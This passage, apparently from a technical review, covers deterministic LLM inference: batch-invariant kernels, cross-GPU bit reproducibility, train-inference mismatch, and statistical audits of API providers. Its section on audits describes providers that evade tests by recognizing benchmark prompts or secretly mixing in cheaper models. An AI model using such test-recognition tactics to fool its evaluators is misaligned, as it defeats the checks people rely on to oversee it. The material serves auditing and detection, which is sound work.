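When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without correcting for this mismatch, training became unstable and the reward collapsed. Correcting for it with importance weighting stabilized training. When the two engines agreed bit for bit, training was stable without any correction, and the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was exactly 0. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a similar experiment that trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, in which the reward was lower when the two engines used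 different kernels.

Even if the inference engine is batch-invariant, the trainer must use the same arithmetic for their log-probabilities to match exactly. Xin and colleagues measured how often the two matched on a token while training Llama-3.1-8B. With standard software, 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens matched, depending on the training step. With SGLang's deterministic mode and a trainer that used its own batch-invariant operations, 9.9% to 63.9% matched. When the trainer used the same kernels and settings as Detent, every token matched.

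They also repeated a training recipe that was already known to collapse in BF16. With standard software, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's success rate on AIME 2024 math problems fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching engines, the reward reached 0.843 and training remained stable through step 600, but each token took 18% longer. The experiment compared only one run of each kind, on a recipe chosen because it fails, so it shows that removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse but not how often ordinary training needs it.

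Keeping two engines identical also takes continuing work. According to vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), earlier methods that put matching kernels into both engines still required developers to keep two versions of the model aligned. Some teams use FP16 instead of BF16, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

### The objection that determinism hides behavior

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) that deterministic inference hides a model's range of behavior. This is a serious problem for safety testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time when it samples at temperature 1. Testers who use greedy decoding get only one answer and may never find the dangerous one. With 100 independent samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 samples, it is about 95%.

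The objection is a good reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but batch-invariant kernels don't require greedy decoding. They keep the rounding consistent and leave the sampling random. A tester can use 300 different seeds, record them all, and later replay the one that produced a dangerous answer. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 and replayed them in other batches and with different amounts of cached text. All 512 matched bit for bit.

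Uncontrolled rounding would be a poor substitute for sampling with many seeds. It mostly affects near-ties between tokens, so it would rarely reveal a behavior that needs several unlikely tokens in a row.

### Testing a deployment

A deterministic mode may not cover every model and option, so an operator should test the exact production set-up. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines batch invariance to cover the batch size, the other requests in the batch and the request's position in it, so a test should vary all three. LMSYS's test suite runs one prompt at several batch sizes, mixes short and long prompts, and batches prompts that share beginnings of different lengths. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, one group of prompts produced 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, while every group produced only one in deterministic mode.

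A stricter test compares the logits themselves. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, did this for vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes with two kinds of attention kernel, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and Triton. The table shows how many comparisons matched in some of their tests:

| Mode and attention kernel | Model | Different batches | Different prefill chunks | Prefill against decode | Cached against uncached |
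|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

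The prefill-against-decode test compares the logits a model produces while generating an answer with those another copy of the engine produces, at the same positions, when given the same text as a prompt. SGLang's Triton kernels fail this test because they use different algorithms for prefill and decode. The mismatch matters if the server reuses cached answers in later turns or if a trainer recomputes the probabilities. A server without caching can fail the test and still give the same answer to the same prompt.

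Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of validated models, and its outputs do not always repeat exactly. Some of its layers attend to only a limited number of previous tokens. FA3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to enforce this limit, and that choice also changes how it divides the sums. A long request can therefore change the rounding in a short one in the same batch.

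Outputs may match in most comparisons even without a deterministic mode. When Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with standard settings, only 5 of 26 comparisons failed in SGLang and 2 of 23 in vLLM. The operator should therefore also run the test with the deterministic mode off. If no comparison fails in that run either, the test is too weak to show that the mode works.

The test requests should also differ in their sampling settings. Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode were repeatable when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling. The outputs changed in all 20 tests in which one neighboring request used greedy decoding or top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens.

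In production, a failure to repeat an output usually looks like an ordinary answer with slightly different wording. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 GSM8K questions at three levels of load on standard SGLang. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 questions, but its final answer changed on only 33. Checking only final answers would therefore miss most failures, which is another reason to compare log-probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a KL divergence above 0 is the warning sign.

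Some systems stop instead of risking a different result. Detent reports an error if a batch violates the conditions for its fixed settings. Vosti, an engine by Qin and colleagues, rejects any kernel configuration that its developers haven't approved.

Vosti also comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling, batching and caching can't change a request's logits, assuming the compiler and the GPU work as expected. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof doesn't show that the outputs are correct. As Qin and colleagues note, an engine that returned all-zero logits for every prompt would also be deterministic, so the operator needs to test separately whether the answers are right.

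## Getting identical bits from different GPU types and GPU counts

A batch-invariant kernel can give the same bits at every batch size on each GPU type but still give different bits on an A100 than on an H100. The kernel fixes how it divides a long sum into steps, but the tensor core does the adding within each step, and A100 and H100 tensor cores round differently.

Operators who control their hardware can avoid differences between GPU types by using only one type. Those who need several types can reduce the differences by computing at higher precision, or try to remove them by controlling every operation that might round differently.

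### Computing in higher precision

Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast to get the stability of FP32 without storing the whole model in FP32. It keeps the weights of the linear layers in BF16, converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before using it, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the output text differed for fewer than 3.4% of MATH500 problems when the batch size and GPU set-up changed, compared with over 90% in BF16.

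LayerCast shrinks rounding differences but doesn't remove them, because cuBLAS still sets the reduction order separately on each GPU. Cooper and colleagues found that the decision margins from an A100 and an L40S matched bit for bit at only 4.0% of positions. When one of the GPUs was an H100, 2.3% matched.

Long answers can diverge often even in full FP32. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 FP32 configurations on LiveCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult coding problems. For the two reasoning models, outputs differed between at least two configurations on 24% and 30% of problems, compared with 0% and 7% for the other two models. The reasoning models write much longer answers, so they had more chances to reach a near-tie.

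FP32 is also slow. Yuan and colleagues say it doubles inference time compared with BF16. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) report that each output token takes 4.2 to 13.1 times as long with FP32, but only 1.7 to 2.2 times as long with their own system, HEAL.

HEAL relies on the finding that most of the error arises when a kernel rounds its FP32 result to 16 bits for the next kernel. It splits each activation into a 16-bit value and a 16-bit remainder, multiplies both by the weights on tensor cores, and adds the results. For example, BF16 rounds 1.00012 to 1.0, but storing the remainder in a second BF16 number gives a total of about 1.00012016, which makes the error more than 700 times smaller. HEAL also stores attention's keys and values as 16-bit integers, which are more precise than BF16 for these numbers and take no more space.

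HEAL aims for the same final answers, not the same bits. Zhu and colleagues argue that answers stop changing once the error falls below a threshold, but the margin measurements described earlier suggest that smaller errors only make flips rarer. A benchmark with a few thousand questions is too small to tell a flip rate of one in a million from zero, but those flips would occur in a service with millions of users.

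### ReproFuse's four rules

ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, replaces LayerCast's matrix multiplications with kernels that perform the same operations in the same order on every GPU. It follows four rules:

1. Use only ordinary FP32 multiply-add instructions, whose results the IEEE 754 standard fixes, and never tensor cores.
2. Don't autotune. The kernels have one fixed configuration for small batches and another for long prompts, and both are the same on every GPU.
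3. Let only the length of a sum determine how many parts it is split into. One program adds up each part in order, and a second kernel then combines the parts in order.
4. Ignore the batch size. In batches of up to 64 rows, the additions for one row don't depend on how many other rows there are.

The researchers relaxed each rule in turn. For the first, they compared three kinds of arithmetic in the nine-shape test described earlier, on an A100, an L40S and an H100:

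| Arithmetic | Shapes identical on all three GPUs | Error relative to output scale | Relative time when generating tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 9 of 9 | 0.0000048 | 1 |
| TF32 on tensor cores | 0 of 9 | 0.00076 | 0.42 |
| Three-pass TF32 on tensor cores | 0 of 9 | 0.00000093 | 1.45 |

The three-pass method recovers the precision that TF32 loses and was more accurate than ordinary FP32, but no shape gave identical bits on all three GPUs. More accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't guarantee identical bits. HEAL also runs on tensor cores, so the same limit probably applies to it.

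The second rule helps prevent violations of the first. When an autotuner could select TF32, it did so in 26 of 27 combinations of shape and GPU, because TF32 is faster. The fixed configurations were slower than the fastest ones by 1.4% in the median case and 21.9% in the worst.

Without the third rule, the GPU's size can affect the result. One common method sets the number of parts based on the GPU's number of multiprocessors. For the same multiplication, it used 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100, and outputs differed between GPUs on four of six shapes. When the parts were combined with atomic additions, results varied even on the same GPU, and in most cases 50 runs gave 50 different results. The fixed order was also 4.2% faster than atomic additions in the median case.

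The fourth rule has a limit because ReproFuse switches to its other configuration at 65 rows, which changes the bits. To keep outputs independent of load, an operator has to cap the number of requests that generate tokens together at 64.

### How well ReproFuse works and what it costs

Cooper and colleagues ran ReproFuse on the seven matrix multiplications described earlier. All seven gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100, whereas with cuBLAS, which LayerCast uses, none had matched on all three GPUs.

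They also compared the text that three models generated on four benchmarks. ReproFuse gave the same text on all three GPUs in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. In the remaining one, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the attention kernel caused one problem (0.08%) to differ, as described earlier. LayerCast's text differed in five combinations, on at most 0.51% of problems.

The logits agree less well than the text, because ReproFuse doesn't replace the engine's kernels for attention, normalization and sampling. Decision margins from the A100 and L40S were identical at 98.4% of positions, but margins from the H100 matched theirs at only 9.6%. The median shift with the H100 was 0.0000079 nats, so by the flip formula, about 0.04% of 1,000-token answers would diverge. But anyone comparing log-probabilities bit for bit would see a mismatch almost at once. Fixing this requires an attention kernel that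 follows the same rules.

ReproFuse is 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. LayerCast writes an FP32 copy of each weight matrix to GPU memory and reads it back. ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the multiplication kernel, which halves the weight data the multiplication reads.

ReproFuse gives up tensor cores, so its multiplications took 2.4 times as long as those on TF32 tensor cores for typical decode shapes and 5.6 times as long for prefill. BF16 tensor cores are faster than TF32 ones, so the prefill slowdown is probably larger when compared with ordinary BF16 serving.

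The slowdown during decoding depends on the batch size. Each BF16 weight takes two bytes, and a batch of M requests uses it for M multiplications and M additions, or M operations per byte read. Without tensor cores, an A100 can perform about 12.5 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so in theory arithmetic rather than memory limits speed beyond about 12 simultaneous requests. The threshold is about 26 requests on an H100 and 106 on an L40S. ReproFuse is therefore better suited to benchmarks, audits and small services than to large-scale serving.

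### Keeping the same bits on more GPUs

ReproFuse's tests all used a single GPU. Tensor parallelism can change the order of addition even when all the GPUs are the same type. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) addresses this with a method called Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK).

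Engines divide weight matrices among GPUs in two ways. For some matrices, each GPU computes different output numbers, so every sum stays on one GPU and batch-invariant kernels are enough. For others, including the last matrix in each attention block, every GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their partial results.

TBIK computes each of these sums by adding its parts in pairs, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. Suppose a sum consists of four blocks of products, with totals a, b, c and d. An ordinary kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d on one GPU but (a + b) + (c + d) on two. TBIK always computes (a + b) + (c + d). With one GPU, that GPU does all three additions. With two, one computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and they add the results. With four, each starts with one block, and they exchange and add results in the same pairs.

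The number of GPUs has to be a power of two, so that the boundaries between GPUs fall between branches of the tree. The number of blocks doesn't have to be a power of two. For example, the kernel can first add 24 blocks in groups of three, which leaves eight sums for the tree to combine.

Zhang and colleagues ran each AIME'24 problem in 12 configurations, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They used random sampling with fixed seeds. The table shows the average number of distinct outputs per problem on L40S GPUs:

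| Kernels | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 9.60 |
| Batch-invariant | 7.87 | 7.97 | 7.20 |
| Batch-invariant and TBIK | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, batch-invariant kernels gave consistent outputs across batch sizes on one or two GPUs, but not on four or eight. That makes eight outputs in total: one for one GPU, another for two GPUs, and up to three each for four and eight GPUs. Outputs are probably consistent on two GPUs because there are only two partial results to combine, and a + b always equals b + a.

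With TBIK, the probabilities of the top five tokens also matched exactly. The researchers got the same result on RTX PRO 6000 GPUs but did not compare them with the L40S. TBIK's 16-bit kernels still depend on the tensor cores, so different GPU types may give different bits. The same tree with ordinary FP32 instructions could in principle remove both causes in these layers, though neither research group tested this.

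Serving Qwen3-8B on four H20 GPUs took 22% to 63% longer with the full method than with ordinary BF16. Batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of the increase, and TBIK for another 5 to 30. The tree kernel reached 63% of cuBLAS's speed on large batches, but the engine needs it for only some of the matrices.

Scheduling can still change the output. When GPU memory was tight, vLLM's chunked prefill made outputs vary even between identical runs. To avoid this, Qwen3-32B on two L40S GPUs had to process one request at a time.

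They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning, using tensor parallelism across four GPUs to generate answers but not to train. With TBIK, the generator and the trainer computed exactly the same probability for each token. The trained model solved 73% of the test problems, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones. The test had only 64 problems, so the gap between 73% and 68% is about three problems and could easily be chance.

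### Reproducing cuBLAS in open code

The methods above replace the vendor's multiplication kernels. The kernels by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, instead reproduce cuBLAS's output bit for bit, except for its bug. They work on the H100, GB200 and GB300, and support FP16, BF16 and an 8-bit format.

The kernels fix only the settings that affect rounding, so a developer can still tune the rest for speed. On large multiplications, these kernels ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed. Kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated without a required order of operations were about as fast, at 61% to 88% of cuBLAS's speed.

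With open code, a developer can also merge a multiplication with the operation that follows it and keep the same bits, which a closed library doesn't allow. In tests with typical model shapes, these merged kernels ran at 95% to 168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel. The same approach could help a training engine match an inference engine that uses cuBLAS, or let an operator reproduce old outputs after a library update.

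In principle, one GPU could also follow the reduction order that cuBLAS uses on another, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. It would work only if both GPUs' tensor cores round the same way, as those of the H100 and B200 appear to do for 16-bit inputs.

Yang and colleagues also built programs that check whether two compiled kernels must give the same bits. For each output number, each program works out which values the kernel adds and in what order. It treats a + b and b + a as equal, then reduces the whole calculation to a short signature. If two signatures match, the kernels must give the same bits.

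The researchers tested the checker for NVIDIA GPUs on 51,152 kernel configurations and the one for AMD GPUs on 4,500. Whenever a checker reported that two kernels were equivalent, their outputs matched on every test input. The checkers can miss equivalent kernels, especially for attention. They also analyze an intermediate form of the program, so they would not detect a change made when the vendor's software produces the final machine code.

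An autotuner can use such a checker to search only among kernels that give the same bits, which could relax ReproFuse's ban on autotuning. For one FP16 multiplication on a GB300, all 6,304 configurations proved equivalent, so the tuner could pick the fastest without affecting the output.

### Integer arithmetic and hardware from other manufacturers

Integer sums that stay in range don't depend on the order of addition. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes an exception for hardware that saturates, which means it replaces a total that is too large with the largest number it can store. If that number is 127, then (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

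Kernels can still round differently when they convert integer totals back to floating point, as they did in Chen's experiment, so storing a model's weights as integers does not guarantee identical bits. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, an engine that avoids this problem by using integers for the whole computation. It looks up exponentials in tables, calculates square roots with integer operations, and follows a fixed rounding rule whenever it rescales a number.

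Tritify produced logits with the same SHA-256 hash on an Apple M3 Max and an AMD server processor when running Qwen2.5-0.5B on a 512-token input. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, a 107-billion-parameter model, across three machines, and every layer's output had the same hash as in a run on one machine.

This exactness requires more memory and time. The integer version of GLM-4.5-Air takes 427 GB, or about four bytes per parameter, twice as much as BF16. Even after optimization, one pass over 512 tokens took 11.4 seconds with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The conversion also changes the model slightly. On the 512-token test, the integer version of Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the same top token as the floating-point version at 509 positions. Two parties using this method would therefore have to agree on the integer version as their reference.

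There is less evidence for GPUs. Karim's only demonstration that a GPU and a CPU can give the same bits is one matrix multiplication on an Apple chip. The paper also describes detllm, a separate project by Barry that got the same hash from two generations of NVIDIA GPUs and from AMD, Intel and Apple CPUs. So hardware from different manufacturers can produce identical outputs, at least with methods designed to do so.

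No one has yet demonstrated fast floating-point inference that produces identical bits on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. ReproFuse's rules should in principle work on any GPU that implements the IEEE standard correctly, but Cooper and colleagues call getting identical bits across manufacturers an open problem, because the software differs as well as the chips. Compilers may fuse different operations, and exponentials and square roots can round differently even when every sum matches.

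## Comparing providers that serve the same open weights

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models through APIs. Their customers can't see the weight files or the GPUs. If two providers answer a prompt differently, rounding alone could explain it. But over many sampled answers, rounding barely changes word frequencies or the share of correct answers, while a different chat template or 4-bit weights can change both. Customers can therefore distinguish rounding from these other causes by comparing many answers from each provider.

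*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from three models run on an A6000 GPU with answers from commercial providers and, as a control, from an A100. The table shows how often two statistical tests, explained below, reported a difference. Each test should report a difference about 5% of the time when the models are identical.

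| Model | Compared with | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | A100 | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | A100 | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | A100 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

Changing the GPU triggered the rank test only slightly more often than chance, while Llama at Nebius and Novita differed from the reference almost every time. The result for Gemma at Nebius is less clear. Mistral's 100% figure came from a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character. When the researchers restored the space, the figure fell to 21.1%.

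*Token Arena* (2026) reports that AIME 2025 scores differed by up to 9.5 points across 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. This is weaker evidence because the benchmark has only 30 questions. If each endpoint tried each question once, 19 identical endpoints could easily differ that much by chance.

### What providers change

A provider can keep the model's name and change almost everything else in the inference specification. Of these common changes, only the first alters the weight hash:

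| Change | Weight hash | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a quantized copy | Different | Precision of the weights |
| Quantizing the weights at load time | Same | Precision of the weights |
| Storing attention's keys and values in 8 bits | Same | Precision of attention |
| Changing the chat template or adding a system prompt | Same | The model's input |
| Changing the sampling defaults | Same | How the engine picks tokens |
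| Changing the tool-call parser | Same | Which outputs count as valid tool calls |
| Shortening the context limit | Same | How much text the model can use |
| Introducing a serving bug | Same | Depends on the bug |

With load-time quantization, the engine reads the original 16-bit file and rounds the weights as it loads them. A simple 4-bit scheme divides a group of weights by a common scale and rounds each result to a whole number from −7 to 7. For a group of 0.52, −0.13 and 0.07, the scale is 0.52/7, or about 0.074, and the engine stores 7, −2 and 1. The GPU then computes with 0.52, −0.149 and 0.074. The second weight has changed by 14%, far more than BF16 rounding could cause. The hash still matches because the file on disk hasn't changed.

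An unquantized model can also come from a different file. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) set out to compare inference engines on the same weights, but Ollama, a program for running models locally, loaded an FP16 file from its own registry. The paper's results therefore mix the effects of the engine and the file.

Sampling settings vary even when customers try to fix them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 36 endpoints at temperatures 0 and 1. Six showed no detectable difference, which suggests they ignored the setting. The researchers had earlier found that Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own API. This penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, so even the official service doesn't sample directly from the probabilities the published weights produce.

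*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers offer different context windows for the same model. A shorter window can rule out tasks with long inputs, such as searching a large code repository.

Templates can differ unintentionally. Llama 3.2's template includes a date, which alone produced up to 37.6% apparent divergence between GPUs in tests by Cooper and colleagues. The date would also distort a comparison of providers if one inserted the current date and another a fixed one.

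### Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 providers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes their weights and also sells access to the models. After users complained about other providers, it began testing how those providers' versions of Kimi K2 make tool calls, which are structured requests for software to run a function such as a web search. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which some providers' coarse tool-calling statistics were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference.

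Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and records which answers end in a tool call. Its similarity score is

F1 = 2m / (p + o)

where p is the number of requests on which the provider's model called a tool, o is the number on which the official API did, and m is the number on which both did. The verifier also checks what share of the provider's calls have the required structure. These are the results from November 15, 2025:

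| | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Official API in repeated runs, average F1 | 84% | 76% |
| Official API in repeated runs, lowest F1 | 82.71% | 75.81% |
| Lowest F1 that Moonshot accepts | 80% | 73% |
| Below that limit | Groq 69.52%, Nebius 50.60% | Novita 72.22%, Chutes 68.10% |
| Valid tool calls, other providers and engines | 72% to 100% | 83% to 100% |

Because sampling is random, a score of 72% should be compared with the official API's average of 76% on Kimi K2 Thinking, not with 100%. Novita missed the limit by less than a point. On the other model, Nebius scored 32 points below the official API's worst run, a gap far too large to be chance. Nebius made 644 tool calls, while the official API made 1,274. Nebius's F1 of 50.60% implies that about 485 of its calls matched official ones, so its main problem was calling tools too rarely.

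vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such failure step by step. Kimi K2 0905 ran on vLLM with the published weights, but it made only 218 valid tool calls in Moonshot's test, compared with 1,286 on the official API. The investigation found three problems:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. For security, vLLM passed only the options that the template function explicitly declared, and this one was not declared.
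- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it from a string to a list. The template then inserted the list's program code into the prompt.
- The parser expected tool-call labels such as `functions.search:2`. If the model wrote `search:2`, the parser failed and discarded the whole call.

After fixes to the template, the same test gave 1,007 valid calls and an F1 of 83.57%, within the official API's own range. Another 318 calls were still invalid. Some were for tools the request hadn't offered. The official API prevents this by restricting the tokens the model can generate. None of these problems involved the weights or rounding.

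Sampling settings were another common cause. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the abnormal benchmark scores reported for K2 Thinking to misused settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own API in thinking mode. Its newer test suite first checks that a provider enforces the right settings, then runs benchmarks for images, long reasoning, tool calls and coding. The long-reasoning test is meant to expose cache bugs and quantization damage that don't show up in short answers. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so most customers will need a less demanding test.

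### Anthropic's serving bugs

A developer that serves its own model can also change its behavior by accident. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude's weights are not public, but a provider of open weights could make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives these causes:

- From August 5, Anthropic's routing system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at the peak on August 31, after a routine change to load balancing.
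- From August 25, a configuration error on TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers.
- A code update exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most likely token from consideration.

The compiler bug looked much like rounding noise. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32, so two operations could identify different tokens as the most likely. Engineers had worked around one symptom in December 2024, and removing the workaround the following August exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the top tokens. The routine failed only at certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic replaced it with an exact routine and moved more operations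 to FP32.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer's test could have missed it too, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there as well. One customer could therefore get many bad answers while another got none. The extent of misrouting also depended on the access route. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but on Amazon Bedrock misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic said in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never intentionally degrades quality because of demand.

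### Two tests that need only the provider's text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample test. The customer sends each prompt several times to both the provider and a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

The test compares two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. The distance between the two sets is the average count for pairs of reference answers plus the average for pairs of provider answers, minus twice the average for pairs with one answer from each set. If these averages are 12, 14 and 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to 0. To see how large a distance can arise by chance, the customer can shuffle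 the answers between the two sets and recompute the distance many times.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the text. It was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from FP32, though a customer who wants to ignore rounding may prefer that. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples. It always detected swaps between different models, except within the Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75%.

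Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven failed, even though either FP32 or FP16 was accepted as correct. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. The most expensive audit cost $0.93. These results are too old to use for choosing a provider.

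The rank test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, but 100 reference answers from the trusted copy. To score an answer, the test uses the trusted copy to rank all possible tokens by probability at each position, then averages the logarithms of the chosen tokens' ranks. If the provider's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 reference answers, the test assigns that prompt a value of 0.37. If the models are identical, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

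Zhu and colleagues gave both tests 100 provider answers of up to 30 tokens. They also varied the share of requests that went to a quantized copy, because a provider might substitute only some of them. The table shows the detection rate averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%:

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, Model Equality Testing | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
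| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

A rate of 5% is no better than the false-alarm rate, so both tests mostly missed 8-bit quantization. Gao and colleagues had more success with 8-bit models, but they used 250 longer answers, a higher temperature and full substitution. The rank test did better on hidden system prompts that weaken a model's safety training, with average detection rates of 86% to 90%.

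A dishonest provider can also try to evade a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognize benchmark questions and answer them with the correct model, or that randomly mix the correct model's answers with a cheaper model's. The rank test is harder to recognize because it uses ordinary user prompts and sends each only once. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knows the method.

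### Allowing for legitimate differences

Both tests can flag an honest provider just because it uses different sampling settings. The 2026 test by Mei and colleagues is meant to allow for such differences and find individual answers that still look out of place.

The test runs the claimed model over each answer and measures the surprisal of every token, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. To score an answer, the test takes the difference between its total surprisal and the total expected under the model, then divides that difference by its standard deviation. It then chooses one temperature for the whole batch that brings the average score as close to 0 as possible, which absorbs changes that affect all answers. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit set by running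 the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. For each model below, they simulated a provider that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but secretly answers 10% of 200 requests with the other model:

| Secret substitute | Detected, answers up to 30 tokens | Detected, answers up to 400 tokens |
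|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same older model from different services, so serving choices can determine whether the test detects a substitution. With the same allowance for legitimate settings, adapted versions of the two earlier tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison on short answers.

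Because of this tolerance, endpoints with 4-bit floating-point weights passed almost every time on short answers. A customer who was promised 16-bit weights would want to catch them, so customers need to decide which configurations are acceptable before choosing a test.

### Detecting changes over time

A provider can pass a comparison and later change its service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, 34 of them for open-weight models. When the researchers asked about them, Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details.

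Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cheaply monitor APIs for changes by finding prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost tied. They send very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that give more than one answer. If each of two tokens appears half the time, three tries reveal both 75% of the time. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

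They found such prompts on about three quarters of 131 endpoints. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

A new GPU type or engine version could also break the tie without any change to the weights, and the method does not distinguish between these causes. An alarm therefore justifies a fuller comparison but does not prove substitution.

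### API seeds and backend fingerprints

Some APIs accept a seed or return a label for the provider's setup. OpenAI introduced both in November 2023. It promised only a best effort to repeat an answer for the same seed and settings, and offered the label, `system_fingerprint`, to show customers when the backend configuration had changed.

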